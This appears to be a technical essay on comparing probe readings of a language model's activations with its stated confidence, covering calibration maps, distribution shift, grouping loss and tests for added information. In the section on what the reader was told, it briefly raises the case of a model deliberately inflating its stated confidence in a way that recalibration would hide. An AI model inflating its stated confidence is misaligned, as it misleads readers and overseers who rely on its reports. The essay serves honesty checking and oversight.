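The probe was better calibrated for all six judges on JudgeBench and worse for all six on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the probe was too cautious on RewardBench, the easier benchmark, while the judges tended to state high confidence, which happened to match their high accuracy there. They suggest that caution is an advantage where false positives are harmful, as in medical or legal advice.

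But the caution probably comes from the training mix rather than a general tendency of probes, since the Brier score penalises a probability 10 points too low exactly as much as one 10 points too high. A probe trained on moderately hard questions should be too cautious on easy ones and overconfident on very hard ones, as the trivia probe seems to have been on SimpleQA. Overseers therefore can't assume that a probe's errors will be cautious ones.

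A test with a fixed base rate isolates the other cause, movement in the scores. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, built a probe that detects violations of written rules, such as those on data protection and healthcare privacy. The problem of scale is the same as for a probe that detects whether answers are correct. They fitted the probe in each of 20 regulatory domains and applied it to the other 19, giving 380 combinations.

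| | Same domain | Other domains |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 |
| ECE after Platt scaling | 0.023 | 0.156 |

The ranking got only slightly worse, but the average ECE rose almost sevenfold, and in the worst 5% of combinations it was about 0.40 or higher. Half of the cases in every domain were violations, so a changed base rate can't explain the increase, and the base-rate correction would not have changed any of the probabilities. Some of the error is sampling noise, since the test sets had only 32 to 200 cases, but the same noise affects the within-domain figure.

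Sadhu and colleagues also found that deleting the rule from the text didn't lower the AUROC. The probe apparently responds to general signs of wrongdoing rather than to whether a case breaks the rule. Such signs might well separate violations from compliant cases in every domain but be stronger in some than in others. That would preserve the ranking but shift the scale.

In the medical tests of Mishra and colleagues, the ranking also got worse when the questions came from a different exam collection. The probes were trained on questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam. Their average AUROC of 0.775 fell by 0.12 on the medical questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. On MedMCQA, the probes were only slightly better than chance. Moving to medical specialties that were absent from training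 lowered the AUROC by only 0.03.

To find the cause of the drop, Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 MedMCQA questions in the style of MedQA without changing the answers. The AUROC stayed at 0.56, so the format wasn't responsible. The effects of wording and specialty together were too small to account for the drop. They suspect the cause is how exam writers composed the wrong options, but they didn't test this directly.

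When a probe's ranking fails, the activations may still contain the information. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports that, on tasks with long answers, probes trained on one task did poorly on others, but linear probes still did well when trained and tested on the same kind of data. The relation between activations and correctness had changed, so the remedy would be to train a new probe rather than fit a new calibration map.

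### What unlabelled answers can reveal

Unlabelled answers are easy to collect, and their scores show whether the distribution has changed. Saerens and colleagues use them to estimate the new base rate with expectation-maximisation (EM). EM starts with the old base rate as its estimate, corrects every probability for the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate, and repeats until the estimate settles.

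For example, suppose a calibrated probe returns only 0.8 or 0.2, and half of the answers in its calibration set were right. In that set, 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones scored 0.8. In a new batch, 68 percent of answers score 0.8, so the average score is 0.61, which becomes the first estimate of the new base rate. The next two estimates are 0.68 and 0.72, and they eventually converge on 0.80. With that base rate, the corrected probabilities are 0.94 for a score of 0.8 and 0.50 for a score of 0.2.

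However, covariate shift could also explain the batch. The model may find more of the new questions easy, and the probe's scores may already reflect this. Then 0.8 and 0.2 are still correct, 61 percent of the answers are right, and EM makes every probability too high. Both explanations predict the same scores, so unlabelled data can't distinguish them. A few dozen labels could, because answers that score 0.2 would be right 20 percent of the time under covariate shift and 50 percent under the other explanation.

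EM would have failed on two of Xi and colleagues' test sets. On EntityQuestions, the average score was about 0.27, so EM's first estimate of how often the model was right would have been nearly correct, but later rounds would have lowered it and made accurate scores too low. On MATH-500, the average score was below the trivia base rate, so EM would have estimated that the model was right less often on mathematics than on trivia, and lowered scores that were already much too low.

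EM works well when only the mix of classes changes. Saerens and colleagues trained neural networks on artificial data with two equally common classes and then varied the mix. When the true share of one class was 10 percent, EM estimated 14.7 percent on average, and when it was 90 percent, 85.6 percent. Their statistical test for a changed base rate detected every change in all ten runs and gave no false alarms in the ten runs without a change. But the test assumes label shift, so it would probably also have indicated a changed base rate if all the scores had moved for some other reason.

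EM also depends on good calibration in the original domain. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) notes that the method is guaranteed to find the true base rate only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. In practice, a consistent bias seems to matter most. If 60 percent of the calibration answers were right but the probe's average probability was 70 percent, EM would estimate a different base rate even for a new sample of the same questions. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) proves that, with enough data and no real shift, EM returns the starting base rate only if that rate equals the average predicted probability. Platt scaling makes the two equal on the calibration set, but temperature scaling may not.

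The estimate can still be close when the probabilities are moderately wrong. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026), the distance between the estimated and true class shares was 0.069 with calibrated probabilities, 0.077 with biased ones, and 0.355 without any correction. The simulation changed how common each class was, which is the situation EM is designed for.

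Sampling several answers to each new question provides information that a single score doesn't. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement among answers instead of labels. When the calibration and test questions were in different languages, its method had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for token probabilities. But when the type of mathematics changed, a variant that started from token probabilities did worse than those probabilities did unadjusted. Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

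### Remedies and what they assume

The base-rate correction works only if the base rate is known and the scores are distributed as before among right answers and among wrong answers. It is most reliable when researchers changed the mix of right and wrong answers themselves, as in class balancing. If the overseers have to mark new answers to learn the base rate, they should skip the correction and use those marks to refit the constant in the Platt map, as they would for a new prompt format. Refitting doesn't require them to know whether the base rate changed or all the logits shifted.

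A small new calibration set is therefore the most dependable remedy, if it represents the new questions and the probe still ranks their answers well. The number of labels needed depends on the base rate. If a model is right 94.4 percent of the time, only five or six of 100 answers will be wrong, and these provide most of the information about the constant. Even if the slope were known, the 95 percent interval around a probability of 93 percent would run from roughly 86 to 97 percent. Where the ranking has failed, as on MedMCQA, a refitted map would give nearly every answer a probability close to the base rate.

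Training a probe on mixed data can help before any labels exist for the new questions, if those questions resemble something in the mix. Sadhu and colleagues trained probes on ten of eleven collections of compliance and safety data and tested each probe on the collection left out. The average AUROC was 0.728, compared with 0.849 for probes trained on the test collection itself. A classifier that used only word frequencies also scored 0.728. When they left out all the safety data or all the compliance data, the AUROC on the missing type fell to about chance, at 0.55 for safety and 0.48 for compliance. Overseers can also leave out one domain at a time to estimate how large the calibration error might be on the next new domain.

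The overseers can also decline to give a probability for unfamiliar questions, but they need a way to recognise them, and a simple measure of how different the text looks may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues tried their probes on 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. By every surface measure they used, these were further from the training questions than either exam collection was. Yet the AUROC for the two larger models was 0.68 and 0.70, well above the result on MedMCQA. Without labels from the new domain, the overseers could still use the scores to choose which answers to check first, but they would have no probability to compare with the stated 70 percent.

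## Measuring the stated number before comparing it

The stated 70 percent also needs checking, because it depends on how the overseers ask for it, just as the probe's score depends on the layer and the prompt.

### Three ways to ask for confidence

Ghosh and colleagues asked their small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats:

- a whole number from 0 to 100 for the chance that the answer is correct
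- one of five labels: certain, fairly confident, somewhat unsure, mostly guessing or no idea
- a choice between answering and passing, with 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass

If all three formats measure the same confidence, they should rank the questions in roughly the same order. Rank correlation measures how similar two orders are, and is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Before the experiment, Ghosh and colleagues set 0.60 as the minimum correlation for treating the formats as interchangeable.

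| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.13 |
| Number and answer-or-pass | −0.07 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.25 |

The correlations were low partly because the numbers hardly varied. Of 15,000 numeric replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Suppose the replies differed only in whether they were below 90, and the models passed on 27 percent of questions. Even if the models passed on every question with a number below 90, the correlation would be only 0.63. This limit made the target hard to reach, but it doesn't explain a correlation slightly below zero.

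Labels such as "fairly confident" have a different problem, because someone has to decide what probability each one stands for. Ghosh and colleagues first gave each label the share of replies with that label that were correct. They then recognised this was circular, since it makes any set of labels look calibrated, and switched to fixed values chosen without looking at the outcomes.

Larger models also tend to repeat a few high numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its confidence as 100 in 68 percent of its replies, and 79 percent of those answers were right. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85 percent of those answers were right. No model used more than 28 of the 101 available values.

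The AI may therefore state 70 percent only rarely, leaving few labelled answers for checking how often it is correct at that confidence. If 1 percent of 10,000 replies state 70 percent, the overseers have 100 cases, and their estimate of how often those answers are correct has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way.

Changing the scale helps a little. Dai and Wang found that confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers better than confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, for every model they compared. But when they used a scale from 60 to 100 and defined 60 as no confidence, so that 70 was only a quarter of the way up, the models still wrote numbers near the top.

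### Choices under stakes

The answer-or-pass format contains an implied probability. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−2) = 3p − 2

A pass scores 0, so answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being correct is above 2/3. At 90 percent confidence, an answer scores 0.7 points on average. Yet when Ghosh and colleagues' models stated a confidence of 90 percent or more, they passed 26.8 percent of the time, or in about 3,500 cases.

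The stated confidence numbers were probably a bigger problem than the decisions to pass. On the 842 test questions for which Ghosh and colleagues had every confidence signal, the models were right only 28 percent of the time. Answering all of them would have lost an average of 1.16 points per question.

One choice shows only which side of 2/3 the model's confidence is on, but the overseers can test other thresholds by varying the penalty. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) derive the general threshold. With a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer, the expected score for answering is at least as high as for abstaining when p is at least λ / (1 + λ).

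| Penalty | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

If the overseers' AI answers at a penalty of 2 and passes at a penalty of 3, its choices imply a confidence between 67 and 75 percent, which fits its stated 70 percent. This second scale has the advantage of not depending on the model's habits with numbers.

However, it assumes that the model aims only to maximise its expected score. Suppose the model also tries to avoid errors regardless of their effect on the score, or has learned in training to be cautious, so that answering carries an extra penalty of c points. It then answers only when 3p − 2 is greater than c, and the threshold rises to (2 + c) / 3. With c = 0.7, the threshold is 90 percent, so a model that states 85 percent and passes could be reporting its confidence accurately. A model trained to be helpful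 may instead get something extra from answering, which lowers the threshold, so we can't work out a model's confidence from its choices without also knowing its aims.

The overseers can at least test whether the choices respond to the stakes. Wang and colleagues tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, at penalties from 0.1 to 100. Neither the stated confidence nor the share of passes changed much. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67 percent when the penalty was 10 or more. Answering would have required at least 91 percent to be justified, and the model's choices matched its stated confidence only 26 percent of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference for any of them.

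These models answered too often for the confidence they stated, whereas Ghosh and colleagues' models passed too often. When a model's choices don't change with the penalty, the thresholds in the table can't measure its confidence.

Even when the stated number and the choice agree, their agreement may reflect something other than accuracy. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question and state their confidence without telling them that a choice would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know". In four models that don't reason before answering, numeric confidence typically had an AUROC 0.20 higher for predicting this choice than for predicting whether the answer was right. For the token probability of the chosen option, the typical difference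 was only 0.02.

Part of the stated number apparently reflects how readily the model stands by its answer, whether or not the evidence supports it. That gap alone doesn't show this, because a number containing only information about correctness would also predict the choice very well if the model abstained whenever the number fell below a cutoff. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that overlapped with the token probabilities. What remained still predicted the choice but was nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

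### The prompt can decide which signal looks better

Kim and Kang measured how much a comparison between two confidence signals depends on the prompt. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its token probability. One version was the bare question, and another was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asks for a short guess and a probability. The table gives averages over 20 model-dataset combinations.

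| | Stated confidence | Token score, bare question | Token score, original prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.702 | 0.568 | 0.757 |
| ECE | 0.433 | 0.309 | 0.308 |
| Mean token score | – | 0.149 | 0.732 |

Stated confidence ranks the same answers better than the token score in one column and worse in the other. The token score's two ECE averages are nearly equal only because its errors are similar in size, even though the score is usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the original prompt.

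Within single combinations, changing the prompt moved the ECE gap between stated confidence and token score by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the average gap of 0.304 after the bare question. The AUROC gap moved by 0.189, more than its original 0.145. On each measure, which signal was better clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations.

Most of the effect came from the instruction to give a short answer, not from the request for a probability. Without that instruction, a model may well begin with a full sentence, which would give the short answer a low probability even when the model could answer correctly.

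The stated number also depends on wording. Kim and Kang gave models the answers and had them write only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave a right answer 15 points more confidence when it appeared in the dataset's main spelling than when it appeared as an accepted alternative. Across all four datasets, they gave a right answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

Kim and Kang didn't test probes, but activations also depend on the preceding text. The overseers should therefore take the probe's reading, the stated number and the mark from the same reply to the same prompt. Kim and Kang also fitted an isotonic calibration map to token scores from one prompt and used it on the other. The Brier score was 0.12 to 0.15 worse than with a map fitted to the prompt it was used on.

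### Giving the stated number its own calibration map

Even under a fixed prompt, a comparison can favour the probe unfairly. Sarfati and colleagues studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast news events. The prompt asks for a short answer and a probability p, and promises a reward of −(1 − p)² if the answer is right and −1 − p² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected reward is

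−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)(1 + p²)

The slope of the expected reward in the stated confidence p is 2(q − p), where q is the model's real confidence. The expected reward is highest when p equals q, so a model maximizes it by stating its real confidence.

Sarfati and colleagues collected ten forecasts for each of 302 questions and compared the stated probabilities with a probe that reads layer 21.

| | ECE | AUROC |
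|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.044 | 0.756 |
| Stated confidence | 0.093 | 0.758 |

The probe's calibration error was less than half that of the stated numbers. But Sarfati and colleagues had trained the probe on thousands of forecasts already marked right or wrong, so it had learned the probability scale from those results. Nobody had used the results to correct the stated numbers. Since both signals ranked the forecasts equally well, the difference in calibration error may come entirely from the probe's training on those results.

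The pattern of errors suggests that a calibration map would help. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were about right, but forecasts at 0.75 were right only 44 percent of the time, and those at 0.93 only 70 percent. A Platt curve through the last two points would turn 0.50 into 0.26, distorting the part of the scale that was already accurate. Isotonic regression would fit this pattern better. It would probably give everything from about 0.45 to 0.75 nearly the same value, so a stated 70 percent from this model would become roughly 45 percent.

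A fair comparison therefore uses the stated number after it has been through its own calibration map, fitted to the same kind of labels as the probe's. Otherwise the comparison mixes the benefit of reading activations with the benefit of having labels. The second benefit can be large. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on one set of factual questions from 0.568 to 0.008. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.302, because it can't move a number from above 50 percent to below it.

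A signal may have a low ECE after recalibration and still be useless. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) found that Platt scaling and beta calibration often cut the calibration error from above 0.4 to below 0.03, but the recalibrated numbers were too similar to separate right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration doesn't usually improve the ranking either. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), all 22 Platt maps fitted to stated confidence had a positive slope, so they left the order unchanged.

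Several studies of probes include recalibrated stated confidence as a baseline. For Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, Xi and colleagues fitted an isotonic map that made stated confidence as well calibrated as the probe and lowered its Brier score from 0.184 to 0.128. The AUROC of stated confidence stayed at 0.825, below the probe's. The probe was therefore still better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the most striking difference, the large gap in raw ECE, disappeared once both signals had been fitted using labels.

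Yang and colleagues made the same comparison for three models on seven datasets. They asked each model how likely it was to answer a question correctly, then measured the squared error between that stated probability and the model's expected accuracy. The table shows the number of datasets on which the probe had the lower error.

| Model | Probe beats raw stated confidence | Probe beats isotonic stated confidence |
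|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7, with one tie |

For gpt-oss-20b, even the raw stated number was usually better than the probe. This may be because the model can write out some reasoning before it states a number, while the probe reads only the end of the prompt.

Sarfati and colleagues also included the baseline in a test on competition mathematics, using a Qwen3-8B model trained to state calibrated confidence. The recalibrated stated number had an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still had the best AUROC, at 0.929, ahead of the next best signal's 0.865.

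Probes often beat recalibrated stated confidence, but by much less than the raw ECE suggests, and they don't beat it for every model. Overseers therefore have to run the recalibrated baseline on their own model.

### What the reader was told and what it is worth

Recalibrating the AI's stated confidence makes the comparison with the probe fair, but it also replaces the number the reader saw. For example, if the AI writes 95 percent and its answers at that level are right 70 percent of the time, the recalibrated number is 70 percent. If the calibrated probe probability is also 70 percent, the two match, even though the number the reader saw was 25 points higher.

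An honesty check needs the model's original stated number, in the format the reader saw. If a model deliberately and consistently inflated its stated confidence, a calibration map would undo the inflation and hide it. A gap between the original number and the probe-derived probability doesn't prove dishonesty, since a habit of writing 95 would also produce one, but the reader is misled either way.

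To check reliability, overseers need the recalibrated number, because they want to know how much they can learn about the answer from the stated one. They can also change the format for this purpose. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) weighted the possible digits by their token probabilities instead of using only the number the model wrote, and this ranked answers better. The weighted number is a better signal for overseers, but the model never gave it to the reader.

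The overseers could show users the recalibrated number instead of the model's own, so users of the forecasting model would see about 45 percent where it had written 70. That would make the displayed number more reliable on questions like those in the calibration set, but it wouldn't change the number the model states.

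## Why two calibrated numbers can disagree about the same claim

Suppose the overseers have fitted one calibration map to the probe score and another to the stated number, and new answers confirm that both are well calibrated. Both numbers are now frequencies, but they can differ on every claim even if both are perfectly calibrated, so a gap between them does not by itself show an error in either.

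Suppose an AI states 70 percent confidence in each of 100 claims, and 70 of them are true. The probe assigns a probability of 90 percent to half of them and 50 percent to the other half.

| Probe | Claims | True | Share true | Stated | Probe minus stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% | 70% | +20 points |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 70% | −20 points |

The stated number is calibrated, because 70 of the 100 claims are true. The probe is also calibrated, because its probabilities match the share of true claims in each half. Yet the two numbers differ by 20 points on every claim.

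Suppose another probe instead returns 70 percent for every claim because that was the base rate in its calibration set. It is calibrated, as any forecast of the base rate is, and it matches the stated number on all 100 claims. But it would match even if the activations contained no information about the answers, so the agreement is no evidence that the stated 70 percent is a good estimate for any particular claim.

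### One claim belongs to many groups

A calibrated probability is the share of claims in a group that are true. The stated 70 percent is the share among claims for which the AI wrote 70, and the probe's 90 percent is the share among claims whose activations give that score. The same claim can belong to both groups, so its two numbers can differ even when both are calibrated.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) illustrates it with the probability that a woman called Alice will die within a year. An insurer could use the death rate among women her age, among women her age with high blood pressure, or among a group that also matches her job and weight. Each group gives a different rate, and a group that matches Alice in every respect would contain too few people to measure a rate.

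The claim is already true or false, so a perfect signal would return 1 or 0, not a true probability somewhere in between. Rossellini and colleagues give an example where an outcome occurs 75 percent of the time and the input reveals whether it will occur in each case. A forecast of 75 percent every time is still perfectly calibrated.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) doesn't regard this disagreement as a real problem, and recommends choosing a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about. If the overseers want to know how far users can rely on the AI when it writes "70 percent", the relevant group is every claim with that number. If they want to decide which of those claims to check first, the probe's smaller groups are more useful.

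### Grouping loss

The stated number in the example has no calibration error, but it is the same for claims with a 90 percent chance of being true and claims with a 50 percent chance. The resulting error is called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated cancer test that assigns everyone in a group a 60 percent risk. Half the group could all have cancer, while only 20 percent of the other half do.

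For the Brier score, grouping loss is the average of (Q − C)². Here C is the share of right answers among all cases with the same score, and Q is the probability given everything in the input. The expected Brier score is then the sum of three parts:

Brier score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The irreducible loss is the loss that would remain if the forecaster knew Q for every case. Nobody knows Q, but splitting cases with the same score into subgroups puts a lower bound on the grouping loss. In the example, the probe splits the claims stated at 70 percent into two subgroups whose frequencies are each 20 points away from 70. The grouping loss of the stated number is therefore at least 0.20², or 0.04. A better probe might split the claims further and raise this bound.

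Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, measured this for language models. They asked about birth dates, company founders and composers, with around 10,000 questions of each kind. A decision tree sorted the questions into eight groups using the model's last-layer activations, so it worked much like a probe.

For Mistral-7B's stated confidence about composers, ordinary isotonic calibration cut the calibration loss from 0.95 to below 0.001, but the grouping loss only fell from 0.096 to 0.091. Fitting a separate map for each of the eight groups reduced the grouping loss to 0.009. These figures use Brier's original scale, which gives values twice as large as the modern one. On the modern scale, 0.091 is about 0.046, so the groups' frequencies were typically about 21 percentage points from the calibrated number, as in the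 invented example. The size of the grouping loss depends heavily on the kind of question. For birth dates and founders, it was below 0.01 even before calibration.

### Splitting the Brier score

An older way of splitting the Brier score uses only quantities that a researcher can estimate from scores and outcomes. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits it to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who published it in 1973:

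Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average squared gap between each forecast and the share of right answers among cases with that forecast. Despite its name, lower is better, and a calibrated forecast has a reliability of 0.
- Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the overall base rate. Higher is better.
- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. This is the Brier score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate, and it is the same for every signal tested on the same answers.

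The table applies this to the 100 claims and adds a probe that sorts them the same way but overstates the difference, returning 100 and 40 percent instead of 90 and 50.

| Signal | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated 70% | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Probe, 90% or 50% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Exaggerating probe, 100% or 40% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

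The exaggerating probe has an ECE of 0.10, while the stated number has an ECE of 0. But the probe has the better Brier score, because its resolution more than makes up for its calibration error. Shi and colleagues' linear probe showed the same pattern after Platt scaling.

The gap between two calibrated numbers can measure how much more information one of them carries. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, calls one calibrated forecast at least as refined as another if, across all cases where the second forecast has the same value, the first forecast averages to that value. The calibrated probe meets this condition, since 90 and 50 average to 70. The average squared gap between two such forecasts equals the difference in their resolution. Here both are 0.04, so the 20-point gaps come entirely from the probe's extra information, not from an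 error in either number.

### A matched comparison on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues measured these quantities for three signals on the same 842 test questions. The questions came from ten cells, each pairing one model with one question group. The models answered 28 percent of the questions correctly. Stated confidence here means the five-label format. Ghosh and colleagues then calibrated the signals within each cell.

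| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence and the probe have almost the same ECE with ten bins, but with 15 bins the probe's rises to 0.050 and that of stated confidence to 0.037. Sampling has about twice their ECE but the best Brier score, because its resolution is twice that of stated confidence. The uncertainty is 0.202 for all three signals. Stated confidence removes 16 percent of it, the probe 25 percent and sampling 31 percent. Sampling also takes about ten times as much computation.

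Stated confidence has a low ECE because it stays close to the base rate. In nine of the ten cells, its calibrated value never exceeds 50 percent. The probe might have done better if Ghosh and colleagues had trained it on correctness instead of on agreement among samples.

Even these resolutions may overstate how well the signals distinguish between questions. Calibrating within a cell gives every signal that cell's base rate, even if the signal contains no information. If the accuracy of the ten cells had a standard deviation of 18 points, a forecaster who knew only those accuracies would have a resolution of 0.032, the same as that of stated confidence.

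The same problem affects correlations. The rank correlation between raw stated confidence and raw probe scores was only 0.086, but it rose to 0.83 after calibration within cells. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of this rise to differences in difficulty between cells. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of the questions right in one cell and 70 percent in another, and both signals are pure noise. After calibration, both signals give 0.20 for every question in the first cell and 0.70 for every question in the second, so they correlate perfectly. A correlation of 0.83 across cells is therefore poor evidence that the two signals agree about individual questions. To test that, the overseers would have to compute the correlation separately within each cell.

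Counting disagreements on either side of a cutoff can also mislead. With a cutoff of 50 percent, Ghosh and colleagues found 86 questions where calibrated stated confidence was low and sampling agreement was high, and only 9 where the reverse was true. Stated confidence almost never exceeded the cutoff, so the reverse could rarely occur, and the imbalance does not show that the models often state less confidence than their sampling agreement supports. When the researchers subtracted one calibrated number from the other, the average difference was less than one point, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points.

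### How to test whether the probe adds information

You can't tell from a gap on a single claim which number is better, but you can from gaps across many claims. In the 100-claim example, a stated confidence of 70 percent implies that 35 of the 50 claims the probe puts at 90 percent are true. In fact 45 are true, so the stated number is too low for that group, even though it is right on average across all 100. Roth and colleagues prove that whenever two forecasts differ substantially on a large share of cases, at least one of them is measurably wrong on some large group of cases. Correcting that forecast by its average error on the group makes it more accurate, and repeating this leads to two forecasts that almost always agree. They stress that this doesn't guarantee the forecasts are true, since both may still lack information.

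For the overseers, the test has these steps:

1. Collect replies that played no part in training or calibration, and record the stated number, the calibrated probe probability and whether the answer is right.
2. Keep only the replies with the same stated number, such as 70 percent. A wide band such as 60 to 80 would let differences in the stated number itself look like information from the probe.
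3. Split these replies into two groups by the probe's value, at a cutoff chosen before looking at the outcomes.
4. Compare the share of right answers in the two groups. If the group with higher probe values is right more often, by more than chance would explain, the probe adds information to the stated number.
5. Reverse the roles. Keep replies with nearly the same probe value and check whether accuracy still rises with the stated number.

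If accuracy varies in step 4 but not in step 5, the overseers can rely on the probe alone. If it varies in both, they should combine the two numbers. The test doesn't explain why the signals differ inside the model.

The cost depends on the difference they want to detect. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

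n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For 75 and 65 percent, this is 7.84 × 0.415 / 0.01, or about 325 labelled claims per group. The last column of the table assumes that the AI states 70 percent in one reply in a hundred.

| Accuracy in the two groups | Labelled claims per group | Replies to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 3,400 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 | 16,000 |
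| 75% and 65% | 325 | 65,000 |
| 72.5% and 67.5% | 1,300 | 260,000 |

Only the replies that state 70 percent need marking, but even 650 marks are a lot of work if people have to check each answer. The overseers can use replies with every stated number by fitting a logistic regression to both signals:

log-odds of being right = a + b × logit(stated) + c × logit(probe)

If the probe's coefficient c is clearly above zero, the probe adds information beyond the stated confidence. The regression should use the recalibrated stated confidence, because if the raw number has a curved relation to accuracy, the probe could seem to add information just by correcting for the curve. The regression should also include the type of question. Otherwise, the probe may seem to add information only because it distinguishes mathematics questions from trivia, which is easier.

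### What studies of added information have found

Many studies only compare how well the two signals perform, which doesn't show whether they detect the same errors. Kale, for example, found that probes outperformed stated confidence on factual recall, logic and mathematics. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compares probes with output-based confidence in models that write code. In one model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best output signal had 0.838. In another, the probe had 0.677 and the output signal had 0.703. Even two signals with the same AUROC could detect entirely different errors.

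In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) had three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters answer about 6,100 questions on company filings. To hold agreement between samples fixed, Wang kept only the answers that eight further samples all agreed with. Between 15 and 23 percent of these were still wrong. The table gives the AUROC on the kept answers. The combined signal is a classifier trained on token probabilities and the model's own true-or-false verdict, using the same labels as the probe.

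| Model | Probe | Best single output signal | Combined output signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.766 | 0.615 | 0.646 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.701 | 0.550 | 0.540 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.755 | 0.624 | 0.646 |

So the probe detects errors even when all the samples agree. After Wang removed the part of the probe score that a linear model could predict from all the confidence measures, the remainder still correlated with correctness at 0.23 to 0.38. The probe's advantage was smaller among answers on which the samples disagreed, and it wasn't clearly established on a second set of financial questions. In a pilot, a probe that Wang trained on an untrained model with random weights still reached an AUROC of 0.625, so some of what a probe adds may come from surface features of the text. None of Wang's signals was a stated percentage, so the overseers would still have to run the test on the percentages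 their AI states.

The result also depends on what else the baseline includes. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model that runs all its layers four times for each token. The probe read the model's activations over the first 48 tokens of its reasoning about logic puzzles, before it had stated an answer. Adding these activations to a baseline of token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.243. On a second set of puzzles, Kirin also included facts about the question in the baseline, such as its length and the number of proof steps. The gain fell to 0.053, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109.

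Difficulty didn't account for everything, though. When the model gave one right and one wrong answer to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74 percent of pairs. A classifier that used only the text of the prompt and those 48 tokens did so in 75 percent, so an overseer could have found this information without the activations. Once several complete answers were available, using the early probe as well as the agreement among them didn't measurably improve decisions about which questions to leave unanswered.

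*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also finds that activations are little better than features of the prompt at predicting correctness. Over all questions, the probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher, which was within the noise. The probe had a larger advantage, 7.4 points over a word-based classifier, at predicting whether a model would refuse to answer or make something up. The paper's explanation is that the model's own computation determines whether it refuses, so its activations must contain that information. Correctness also depends on the outside world, which the model may not represent.

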